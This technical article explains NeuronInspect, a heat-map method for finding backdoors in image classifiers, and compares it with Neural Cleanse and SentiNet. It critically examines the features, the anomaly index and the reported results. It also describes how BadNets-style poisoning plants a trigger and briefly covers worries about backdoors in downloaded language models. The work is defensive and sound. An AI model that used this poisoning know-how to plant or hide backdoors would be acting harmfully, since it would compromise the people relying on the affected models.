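# Inspecting Machine-Learning Models for Backdoors Before Deployment: NeuronInspect and Other Explanation-Based Methods

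## Backdoored models and what an inspector can examine

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a face-recognition model with a backdoor might identify everyone correctly until a stranger puts on a particular pair of glasses, and then identify the stranger as the head of the company. On clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, the model behaves like one without a backdoor.

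Model inspection means checking a trained model for backdoors before deployment. In explanation-based inspection, the inspector works out which parts of an input push the model towards each possible answer, then looks for an answer whose explanations differ from the rest. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) applied this idea to image classifiers in *NeuronInspect*, which they presented as the first effective method that neither needs an example of the trigger nor tries to reconstruct it.

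### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard method for planting a backdoor in an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label, or class, from a fixed list. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small patch on each copy, changes the copy's label to the class the attacker wants (the target class) and adds the copies to the training set. Training then runs as usual. Because the network is trained on both ordinary and stamped images, it learns the task its user asked for and also learns to assign the target class to images with the patch.

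Huang and colleagues write the stamping as

$$x_b = x(1 - m) + p\,m$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $p$ the pattern and $m$ the mask, a grid of the same size as the image with 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 1 the original pixel vanishes and the pattern's pixel takes its place; where $m$ is 0 nothing changes. (A value in between would blend the two and give a translucent trigger.) The same $m$ and $p$ serve for every image, so an attacker who knows them can set off the backdoor in a picture that the network has never seen.

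Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to make it misclassify one digit as another. The error on stamped images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, so the attack success rate (the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's output) was at least 99.91%. In another version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up, and this worked on more than 99% of stamped images. Every class in that attack is the target for some other class, so a method that looks for one odd class among many may miss it.

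Gu and colleagues then tested photographs of US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They trained three networks, each with a different sticker, and each network classified more than 90% of the stop signs bearing its sticker as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

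### Why a test of accuracy misses it

The usual check on a model is its accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples held back from training. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer and accepts the finished network if its validation accuracy reaches some threshold. The validation images are all clean, so even a network with a perfect score could behave in any way on images stamped with the trigger.

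Planting a backdoor hardly damaged the network's ordinary work on MNIST, which makes this problem worse. Across 90 attacks, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some cases it was slightly lower.

In the traffic-sign experiment, average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones, which Gu and colleagues call comparable. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell in all three backdoored networks, in the worst case from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who also had a version of the network without the backdoor might notice a gap like that, but a buyer with only the backdoored network has nothing to compare it with and would probably conclude that speed-limit signs are hard to classify.

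The buyer also has no realistic chance of finding the trigger by blind guessing. A patch of three by three pixels with 256 shades of grey can take $256^9$ forms, about $5 \times 10^{21}$, not counting its position on the image. Many patches close to the real one would presumably work too, and methods that reconstruct the trigger exploit this with a directed search.

Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one derived from a backdoor-free original. With the trigger present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network derived from the backdoor-free original.

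### Who has reason to worry

Gu and colleagues had in mind people who rent someone else's computers for training or download a ready-made network. Downloading has since become routine for language models. In a joint report of November 2026 with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described American companies building products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The report examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. The committees object partly because these models are hard to trace. A model can pass from product to product under new names, keeping its original training, with no disclosure of where it came from. The committees also found that the security properties of these models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’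 use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the recommendations include an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

Distrust of a supplier is a reason to inspect its model, but it is not evidence of a backdoor, and neither is odd behaviour by itself. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced code 19% more likely to be hackable when the job was for a US defence contractor. This resembles a trigger, since a phrase in the request leads to worse code. But a backdoor in the sense used here is one that somebody planted, and a model could also learn such an association from its ordinary training text. The difference in output does not show which happened.

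Few attacks of any kind on training data have been documented. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three were live systems that kept learning from what the public sent them, rather than finished models that a customer received with a trigger already inside.

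### The inspector's position

In the NeuronInspect setting, an inspector has the finished model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and a few clean inputs of the kind the model is meant to handle. With the weights, the inspector can trace a calculation backwards through the network as well as feed in pictures and read off labels. The inspector does not have the training data or any input that carries the trigger, and does not know the target class or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

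These restrictions reflect how organisations obtain their models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop backdoor detectors. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme concentrated on finished models because many users get theirs from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the original data. Examining the finished model also covers attacks that leave the training data untouched. Poisoned data is the most common route in the research literature, but an attacker with access to the weights can alter them directly, which a search of the training set would not reveal.

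A backdoor can leave traces inside a network. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that appeared to fire only when the sticker was in the picture. But they found these neurons by comparing the network's activity on clean images with its activity on images containing the sticker, and an inspector has only clean images.

Several other defences assume the defender has access to different things, and results for one do not carry over to another. One approach is to clean the training data by finding and removing the poisoned examples, typically before the final model is trained. Activation Clustering, one such technique, groups training examples by the internal activity they produce in a network, in the hope that the stamped ones will form their own group. A buyer without access to the training set cannot use it.

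A run-time filter checks each input as it reaches a working model. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes one that also relies on heat maps, which score how much each part of an input affects a given output. When an image arrives, SentiNet computes a heat map for the class the model chose and cuts out the region that contributed most. It also tries subtracting the parts that support other plausible classes, to separate a patch from the object it sits on. It then pastes the region onto a set of clean images and counts how many switch to the same class. A trigger will switch most of them, but a small piece of an ordinary object will switch few. Large regions can disrupt the model's classification just by covering parts of the image, so SentiNet repeats the test with the region's contents replaced by an inert pattern such as random noise. Across three kinds of attack, it caught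 96.22% of malicious inputs on average and passed 95.36% of harmless ones.

SentiNet therefore needs an input that contains the trigger. Huang and colleagues object that by the time one arrives, it is too late. This seems a little too strong when SentiNet is used as a filter, since it can in principle block the first stamped image it receives. But the objection holds for someone deciding whether to accept a model, because SentiNet has no trigger to cut out if it is run only on clean images.

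After detecting a backdoor, a defender may try to remove it by pruning neurons or training the model further, while keeping the rest of what the model learned. TrojAI studied repair in its later years because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, since a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

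NIST's March 2025 taxonomy sorts defences against backdoors in much the same way. Vassilev and colleagues discuss training data sanitization, trigger reconstruction, model inspection and sanitization (here meaning repair), and certified defences, which include schemes that split the training data among several models to limit the effect of any poisoned part. They define model inspection as analysing a trained model before deployment to determine whether it was poisoned. They name NeuronInspect as an early example, but note that such methods generally assume a fixed trigger pattern. The categories overlap, since trigger reconstruction, which searches for a pattern that makes the model give a chosen output, also examines a trained model. The taxonomy lists DeepInspect under inspection even though it generates trigger patterns.

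### Scores, gradients and heat maps

An explanation-based inspector works with quantities that a user of the model seldom sees. For an image $I$, a classifier first computes a score $S_c(I)$ for every class $c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose three classes score 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of about 0.67. If the second score drops to −1 while the others stay the same, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84, although the evidence for that class has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw scores for this reason when they generated pictures of what a network associates with a class. Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to heat maps.

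The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. If it is 0.3, then brightening the pixel by a small amount $\delta$ raises the score by about $0.3\,\delta$. Doing this for all pixels at once amounts to replacing the network, in the neighbourhood of one image $I_0$, by a much simpler formula:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

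Here $w$ holds one number per pixel (three for a colour image), and $b$ is a constant. In a linear model, the size of each entry in $w$ would be the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, this is an approximation that holds close to $I_0$. Computing $w$ takes one backward pass, the procedure used in training to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivative is with respect to the image.

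These numbers, arranged in the shape of the picture, form a heat map, also known as a saliency or attribution map. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three channels. Small changes to the pixels with high values on the map would move the score most, and in a correctly recognised photograph these pixels tend to lie on the object. SentiNet uses a coarser variant called Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels.

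An inspector can compute a heat map for any class as easily as for the one the model chose. Given a clean photograph of a stop sign, for example, the inspector can compute the map for "speed limit". NeuronInspect computes a map for every class. If the method works, the map for the target class will highlight the area where the trigger would go, even though the photograph contains no trigger.

A gradient heat map made from a clean image may not reveal a backdoor, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and stamping a patch on the image is a large one. In the single-pixel attack on MNIST, the corner pixel is dark in every clean digit, and the trigger makes it bright. A heat map made from a clean digit measures how the score would respond if that pixel became very slightly brighter. That small change might not affect the score, even if fully brightening the pixel changes the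 network's answer.

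## How NeuronInspect turns heat maps into a suspect class

NeuronInspect modifies the plain gradient by changing how the signal travels back through the network. This partly solves the problem of the dark corner pixel, whose effect may not show when the pixel is brightened slightly.

NeuronInspect produces one heat map for every combination of class and clean image. Huang and colleagues tested it on the German traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes, so ten images would give 430 maps. The method reduces each class's maps to a single number and treats a class whose number is far below the rest as the suspected target. This gives the inspector a label and perhaps a bright spot on a map, but not the trigger itself.

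Trigger reconstruction, by contrast, has to solve a search problem for each class $y$:

$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{m,\,p}\; L\big(f(x(1-m)+p\,m),\; y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $m$ and $p$ are the mask and pattern from the stamping formula, and the loss $L$ is small when the network outputs $y$. Huang and colleagues write explanation as a similar search, over a mask with one value per pixel and no coloured pattern. But the procedure they then describe computes each map with one backward pass instead of a search, which is why the method is fast.

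### Removing the softmax

Before computing any maps, the inspector replaces the final softmax with a linear output, so that the network returns raw class scores. Besides depending on the other classes' scores, a probability has a gradient that is hard to compare between classes:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial I}\right)$$

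The factor $P_c$ in front is tiny for almost every class on almost every image. If a network assigns a stop sign image a 0.0001 probability of being a speed-limit sign, this factor makes the entire speed-limit map 10,000 times dimmer. NeuronInspect later adds up the brightness of each map, so with the softmax in place it would mostly rank the classes by their predicted probability.

Raw scores have a weakness too. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every score changes all the gradients without changing the model's predictions.

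### Rectified saliency

The other change concerns the backward pass. Neurons in an image classifier commonly end in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Let $z$ be that input for a given image, and let $r$ be the signal that comes back to the neuron from the layers above it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out three rules for what the neuron should send further back:

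- Plain gradient: send $r$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0.
- Deconvnet, or rectified: send $r$ if $r > 0$, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: send $r$ if both $z$ and $r$ are positive, otherwise 0.

Four made-up neurons show how the rules differ.

| Input $z$ | Returning signal $r$ | Plain gradient | Rectified | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
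| −4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues use the rectified rule and call the result "rectified saliency". They clip negative gradients during the backward pass so that the inspector looks at the areas that contribute positively to the output. This probably means clipping at every ReLU, rather than computing an ordinary gradient and deleting the negative values at the end. *What is Saliency?*, a documentation page for the library keras-vis, describes "rectified or deconv saliency" in very similar words and credits the idea to Zeiler and Fergus. The resemblance suggests that Huang and colleagues used the library, though it doesn't prove it.

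Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead wanted to show which part of a picture had activated a neuron deep inside a network, so they ran the network's operations in reverse to get back to the pixels. They argued that because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, a reconstruction of its output shouldn't contain any either, so they put the returning signal through a ReLU as well. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that this procedure treats convolution and pooling layers exactly as a gradient computation does and differs only at the ReLU.

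The difference matters for backdoors because of the second row of the table, where the neuron outputs 0 on the clean image but the rectified rule still sends the signal through. Suppose the corner pixel has brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, one neuron computes $\max(0,\, 5x - 3)$, and the target's score includes four times that neuron's output. On a clean digit $x$ is 0, so the neuron's input is −3 and its output is 0. The output stays at 0 until $x$ passes 0.6, so the plain gradient at this pixel is 0 and the map is dark there. Yet a fully bright pixel makes the neuron output 2, which adds 8 to the target's score.

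The rectified rule passes a positive signal back through a neuron even when the neuron is off. The signal returning from the score is 4, so it passes, and multiplying it by the weight of 5 gives the pixel a value of 20. The corner therefore lights up on a map made from a clean digit. This is one way to find a trigger location that is, as Huang and colleagues write, "hidden in the weight of the neural network". Guided backpropagation could not light up the corner this way, because it blocks the signal at any neuron that is off.

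The rectified rule also lets signals through silent neurons that have nothing to do with a trigger. If the neuron computed $\max(0,\, 5x - 9)$, no possible brightness would switch it on, but the map would still show a 20. The rule can also miss a trigger that raises the target's score by switching off a neuron that normally lowers the score, because the signal returning to that neuron is negative and the rule discards it.

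*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), which introduced guided backpropagation, notes that neither its rule nor the deconvnet rule computes a true gradient. Since the deconvnet rule ignores $z$, the image can affect the map only through other parts of the network, chiefly max-pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and the backward pass returns the signal to wherever that value came from. As the paper also points out, in a network of convolutions and ReLUs without max-pooling, the deconvnet procedure doesn't depend on the image at all. Consistency from image to image, one of the three things NeuronInspect measures, would then be perfect for every class, because NeuronInspect would produce the same map for a class whichever clean image it used.

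The backward pass ends at the first convolution, whose weights can be negative, so a rectified map can still contain negative pixel values. The map for a colour image also has three values per pixel. Huang and colleagues use a map with one value per pixel but don't explain how they merge the three. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues do, would work.

### What the target's map should look like

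Huang and colleagues expect the heat map of the target class to cover less of the image than the others, although they twice describe it as "least sparse". A few lines later they say the target's explanation should highlight only the location of the trigger, giving "a small sparseness", and their poster for the project describes the target's map as "sparse, centralized and unique". The wording is confusing because the number they call sparseness goes up as a map gets less sparse. The smoothness and persistence numbers likewise go up as a map gets rougher or less persistent, so a low value for any of the three is suspicious.

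**Sparseness** is the L1 norm of the map $M$, which means the sum of the absolute values of its pixels:

$$f_{\text{sparse}}(M) = \sum_{i,j} |M_{i,j}|$$

The thinking is that a backdoored network needs many parts of an image, such as the outline of a sign and the figures printed on it, to recognise an ordinary class, but can recognise the target class from a small patch alone because it has also learned that shortcut. A heat map that highlights only the patch has a small sum. Taking absolute values makes any negative pixels left over from the first convolution add to the sum instead of cancelling the positive ones.

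**Smoothness** is meant to distinguish one compact spot from the same amount of brightness scattered about, since triggers are usually compact. It is the L1 norm of the map's Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours:

$$f_{\text{smooth}}(M) = \|M \circledast f_s\|_1$$

The symbol $\circledast$ stands for convolution, sliding a small grid of numbers $f_s$ over the map. Huang and colleagues don't print the grid. A common version adds up the four adjacent pixels and subtracts four times the pixel in the middle:

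$$f_s = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A single pixel of brightness 1 on a dark map, away from the edges, produces −4 at that pixel and 1 at each of its four neighbours, for an L1 norm of 8. Four such pixels far apart give 32. In a two-by-two block, each bright pixel has two bright neighbours, so the result is −2 at each of the four and 1 at each of the eight dark pixels bordering the block, for a total of 16. Both four-pixel maps have a sparseness of 4, but the block's smoothness number is half as large.

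With this grid, smoothness is at most eight times sparseness, because each unit of brightness contributes at most 8. A dim map therefore gets a low smoothness value however scattered it is. Dividing smoothness by sparseness would remove the effect of brightness, giving 8 for isolated pixels and 4 for the block, but NeuronInspect doesn't do this.

**Persistence** compares maps of the same class made from different images. If the bright area for the speed-limit class is the lower right corner whatever sign is in the photograph, something other than the sign is probably responsible. NeuronInspect converts each map to zeros and ones by applying a threshold, then combines the results with XOR (exclusive or), which for two maps gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

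$$f_{\text{persistent}}(M_1,\dots,M_k) = \|T(M_1) \oplus T(M_2) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k)\|_1$$

$T$ is the thresholding step and $\oplus$ is XOR. On a three-by-three image, a target class might give these maps for two different photographs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \oplus \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

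They differ at one pixel, so persistence is 1. For an ordinary class, the bright pixels might move with the object in the picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \oplus \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here it is 4. Huang and colleagues preferred this comparison to the mean square error and a standard structural similarity index because it performed better in their tests.

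### XOR with more than two maps

With two maps the persistence formula does what it should. With more than two it measures something else, since a chain of XORs gives 1 whenever an odd number of its inputs are 1. This follows directly from the formula as printed. The contribution of a single pixel is:

| Number of maps in which the pixel is bright | 2 maps in total | 3 maps in total | 4 maps in total |
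|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0 |

With three maps, a pixel that is bright in all of them counts as a disagreement, even though it is as persistent as possible. With four maps, the most inconsistent pixel is one that is bright in two, and it counts as agreement.

How much harm this does depends on whether the number of images is odd or even, and Huang and colleagues don't state the number. If it is even, a trigger area that lights up every time contributes nothing, as intended. Pixels that come and go should still contribute about half the time on average. To be exact, a pixel that is bright in each map independently with probability $p$ gives a 1 with probability

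$$\frac{1-(1-2p)^k}{2}$$

For ten images and $p = 0.1$, this is about 0.45, so an even number of images would probably separate a steady class from an unsteady one well enough.

With an odd number, every pixel of the steady area adds one to the target's persistence number. A fully lit trigger of eight by eight pixels would add 64 in a traffic-sign image, which has 1,024 pixels. The target could still have the lowest number if the other classes' bright pixels moved around over several hundred positions. But that would be because its bright area is small, which the sparseness feature already measures, and a larger trigger would look less persistent than a smaller one.

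Comparing the maps in pairs and summing the differences would fix this. A pixel that is bright in $m$ of $k$ maps would contribute $m(k-m)$, which is 0 when the maps all agree and largest when they split evenly. Huang and colleagues may have programmed something like this.

### Adding up features with different units

The three features go into a weighted sum:

$$f_{\text{combine}} = \lambda_{sp} f_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{sm} f_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_{pe} f_{\text{persistent}}$$

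Huang and colleagues combine sparseness, smoothness and persistence because using only one sometimes leads to the wrong class. They set the weights separately for each of their two datasets. The formulas for sparseness and smoothness use one map, while persistence uses all $k$ maps of a class, and Huang and colleagues don't specify how to combine $k$ sparseness values into one. Averaging them is the obvious choice, since adding them would multiply their influence by $k$.

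A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't mention normalising the maps to a common scale. Without this step, an L1 norm measures brightness as well as sparseness. If one map has four pixels at 1, another has a hundred at 0.01, and all their other pixels are 0, the sums are 4 and 1, so the more spread-out map gets the more suspicious number. Dividing each map by its brightest pixel changes the sums to 4 and 100, which puts the maps in the right order. Dividing each map by its own total would instead give every class a sparseness of exactly 1, making the feature useless.

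Without normalisation, a blank heat map would look the most suspicious. It gets the lowest possible combined score, 0, because it has no brightness to add up, no edges and no difference between images. A class whose output hardly responds to the pixels of clean images would also score close to 0, whether or not it had a backdoor. A fixed threshold in the persistence step makes this worse, since a dim enough map has no pixels above the threshold.

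Scale also affects the balance between the features. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's class scores by ten. The network still assigns the same labels, but every map becomes ten times as bright. Sparseness and smoothness increase tenfold, while persistence doesn't grow with them because it is a count of pixels. It may still change, since more pixels now pass the threshold. If the weights stay fixed, persistence loses most of its influence on the sum, and the inspector could reach a different verdict on the model.

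Huang and colleagues may well have normalised their maps without mentioning it. The saliency function in keras-vis returns normalised maps, so if they used that library unmodified, this problem would be much smaller than the formulas suggest. The defaults that TrojanVision's *model_inspection* lists for its version of NeuronInspect weight persistence 100,000 times as heavily as either of the other features, while in Huang and colleagues' settings no weight is more than ten times another. This gap would make sense if the two programs produce maps on very different scales, and it means that weights from one shouldn't be assumed to work in the other. TrojanVision's default threshold is 0. Multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change which pixels lie above 0, so this choice at least makes persistence independent of scale.

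### Picking out the low class

Each class now has one number. Take a model with ten classes and these combined scores, invented for the purpose:

52, 49, 55, 50, 21, 53, 48, 51, 54, 47

The fifth class looks wrong at a glance, but the inspector needs a rule. A common one flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, warn against it because the outlier itself distorts both the mean and the standard deviation. Here, the 21 lowers the mean to 48 and raises the standard deviation to 9.8, so it is only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean and the rule misses it. The rule can never flag anything in a group of ten, because no value among ten can be more than three standard deviations from their mean.

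Huang and colleagues follow Leys and colleagues in using medians. From lowest to highest, the scores are 21, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 55, so the median is 50.5. In the same order, their distances from the median are 29.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 2.5. If the suspicious class had scored 5 instead of 21, the median and the MAD would be the same.

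The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by the MAD:

$$A_c = \frac{|f_c - \operatorname{median}(f)|}{\operatorname{MAD}}$$

The class that scored 21 has an index of 29.5 / 2.5 = 11.8, and the class that scored 47, the next lowest, has an index of 3.5 / 2.5 = 1.4. NeuronInspect flags a class if its index is above 2 and its score is below the median, so it flags only the class that scored 21. A class that scored 80 would also have an index of 11.8, but NeuronInspect would not flag it, because Huang and colleagues expect a target to have an unusually low score. The rule can flag several classes, and if it flags none, the model passes.

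Wang, Yao and colleagues had already used almost the same method in *Neural Cleanse*, including the threshold of 2 and the restriction to low scores. They scored each class by trigger reconstruction, using the size of the smallest pattern that would make the network choose that class. They also applied a factor of 1.4826, which is missing from Huang and colleagues' paper, to make the index comparable to a number of standard deviations, assuming the scores are normally distributed. This factor usually multiplies the MAD.

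In the example, the factor lowers the index of the class that scored 21 from 11.8 to 8.0, so the class is flagged either way. The factor could change the verdict in a borderline case. If the second-lowest class had scored 44 instead of 47, the median and the MAD would be unchanged, and its index would be 2.6 without the factor and 1.75 with it, so the inspector would flag the class only without the factor. Huang and colleagues write that they compare a "normalized anomaly index" with 2, but the only definition they print is the distance divided by the MAD.

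## What NeuronInspect detected in its own tests and in a later one

Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on small image classifiers, two of them clean and the rest poisoned by the researchers. It identified the target class in every poisoned model they list and flagged neither clean one. Another group later ran the method on 80 poisoned models, and on average the target class looked about as normal as the other classes.

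### Digits and traffic signs

Huang and colleagues used the MNIST digits and the German traffic-sign dataset (GTSRB). They poisoned 1% of the training images, with class 5 as the target for digits and class 20 for signs. They list 50,000 training and 35,288 test images for MNIST, which has only 70,000 images in total. They probably swapped the 35,288 with the 10,000 listed for GTSRB training images, since the standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images.

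On MNIST they varied only the size of the trigger:

| Trigger | Anomaly index | Class flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 1.77 | none |
| 1×1 | 3.64 | 5 |
| 2×2 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 3×3 | 6.22 | 5 |
| 4×4 | 6.05 | 5 |

The single-pixel trigger was the hardest to detect, but its index is still well above the threshold of 2. Huang and colleagues don't give the pixel's position. If it was in a dark corner, as in the BadNets attack, the result is some evidence that the rectified rule works as intended. The clean model's index is closer to the threshold than that of any poisoned model.

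The traffic-sign experiment was larger and included a comparison with Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method. Huang and colleagues combined two trigger patterns, two positions (bottom right and upper left) and five sizes, for 20 settings in all. NeuronInspect flagged class 20 and nothing else in every setting, with an index between 3.04 and 4.03. The clean model scored 1.34 with NeuronInspect and 1.42 with Neural Cleanse. Averaging the four settings at each size shows where the two methods part ways:

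| Patch size | NeuronInspect, average index | Neural Cleanse, average index | Settings in which Neural Cleanse flagged class 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4 of 4 |
| 8×8 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 4 of 4 |
| 10×10 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4 of 4 |
| 12×12 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1 of 4 |
| 14×14 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0 of 4 |

With patches up to 10×10 pixels, NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse both found the target every time, although Neural Cleanse also flagged a wrong class once. At 12×12, Neural Cleanse flagged the target and a wrong class in one setting, only wrong classes in two, and nothing in the fourth. At 14×14, it flagged nothing. A 14×14 patch covers 19% of a 32×32 image, so it overlaps the sign. Huang and colleagues argue that this overlap spoils Neural Cleanse's reconstruction of the patch, a step NeuronInspect doesn't need.

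The gap at the smaller sizes may come from the factor of 1.4826, which Neural Cleanse applies and Huang and colleagues' printed formula omits. If they also omitted it from their calculations, NeuronInspect's figures must be divided by 1.4826 to be comparable. The averages would then be 2.1, 2.6, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4, putting NeuronInspect behind Neural Cleanse at 6×6 and 8×8 but still clearly ahead from 12×12 up. All 20 settings would remain above 2, the lowest at 2.05.

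### Several triggers, a faint trigger and the running time

In one of two further tests with less conventional triggers, several patches of the same shape and colour, in different places such as the four corners, all led to the same target. Both methods detected the backdoor, but Neural Cleanse's index fell sharply as the number of patches grew, while NeuronInspect's stayed fairly high. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, lists this robustness as an advantage of NeuronInspect, which also needs less computation.

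The other test used a translucent pattern as large as the image. Huang and colleagues give its transparency as 10%, which presumably means the pattern was faint. NeuronInspect scored 2.24 and flagged the target, while Neural Cleanse scored 1.44 and flagged nothing. This is the narrowest of NeuronInspect's successes, and it depends on leaving out the factor of 1.4826. Dividing by that factor lowers the index to 1.5, which is too low to flag the model.

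The method's success here is also hard to explain. Sparseness and smoothness favor a small, compact bright area, and a trigger spread over the whole image gives no reason to expect one. Perhaps the target's map was unusually steady from image to image, or the network had learned to rely on one part of the pattern. Huang and colleagues don't break the score down by feature, so there is no way to tell.

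The difference in speed is much clearer. On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, NeuronInspect took 3.82 seconds for MNIST's handwritten digits and 54.04 seconds for GTSRB's traffic signs, against 44.37 and 556.94 seconds for Neural Cleanse. That is about a tenth of the time on GTSRB and slightly less on MNIST. Nine minutes is manageable for a single model, but both methods repeat their work for each class. At the GTSRB speed per class, a model with 1,000 classes would take NeuronInspect about 21 minutes and Neural Cleanse about three and a half hours, and larger images would increase both times.

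### What the experiments leave open

The biggest gap in these results is the false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues report one clean model for each of the two datasets, which is too few to estimate it. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still have a one in four chance of passing both. An inspector needs to know this rate because most models presumably have no backdoor, so even a low rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

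Later work shows that testing a detector on a single clean model can be misleading. Neural Cleanse comfortably judged the clean traffic-sign model to be clean, with a score of 1.42. But when *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on ten clean classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it wrongly flagged three. ABS, which looks for individual neurons that can push the output towards one class, wrongly flagged two. NeuronInspect was not in that comparison.

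The poisoned digit models all shared one target class, and the poisoned sign models shared another, so the tests don't show whether the method would find a different target as easily. Class 20 might have produced a fairly dim or compact map even without a backdoor. The clean model's index of 1.34 limits how odd that class can have been in one network, but retraining from a different random start could give a different result. A better test would use each of the 43 classes as the target in turn. Huang and colleagues also don't report how often each trigger worked, and none of their attacks was designed to evade detection.

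Huang and colleagues combined the features using different weights for each dataset. For MNIST, they used 0.1 for sparseness, 1 for smoothness and 1 for persistence. For GTSRB, they used 1, 1 and 10. Multiplying all three weights by the same number does not change the anomaly index, because the distances and the MAD grow by the same factor. The GTSRB weights are therefore equivalent to 0.1, 0.1 and 1, which differ from the MNIST weights only in giving smoothness a tenth of the weight.

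Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose these values. If they tried several and kept the ones that picked out the known target, the published indices overstate how well the method would work on an unfamiliar model, where the inspector has no known target to tune on. The inspector could train a few poisoned models to tune on, but that would take far longer than the 54-second inspection and would require training data, which Huang and colleagues assume the inspector doesn't have.

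### What each feature contributed

An ablation, in which the experimenters remove parts of a method to see what each one does, gives some idea of how much depends on the combination:

| Version | Anomaly index | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 4.03 | 20 |
| Sparseness only | 1.73 | none |
| Smoothness only | 1.36 | none |
| Persistence only | 2.90 | 20, 26, 12 |
| All three, with persistence measured by mean square error | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
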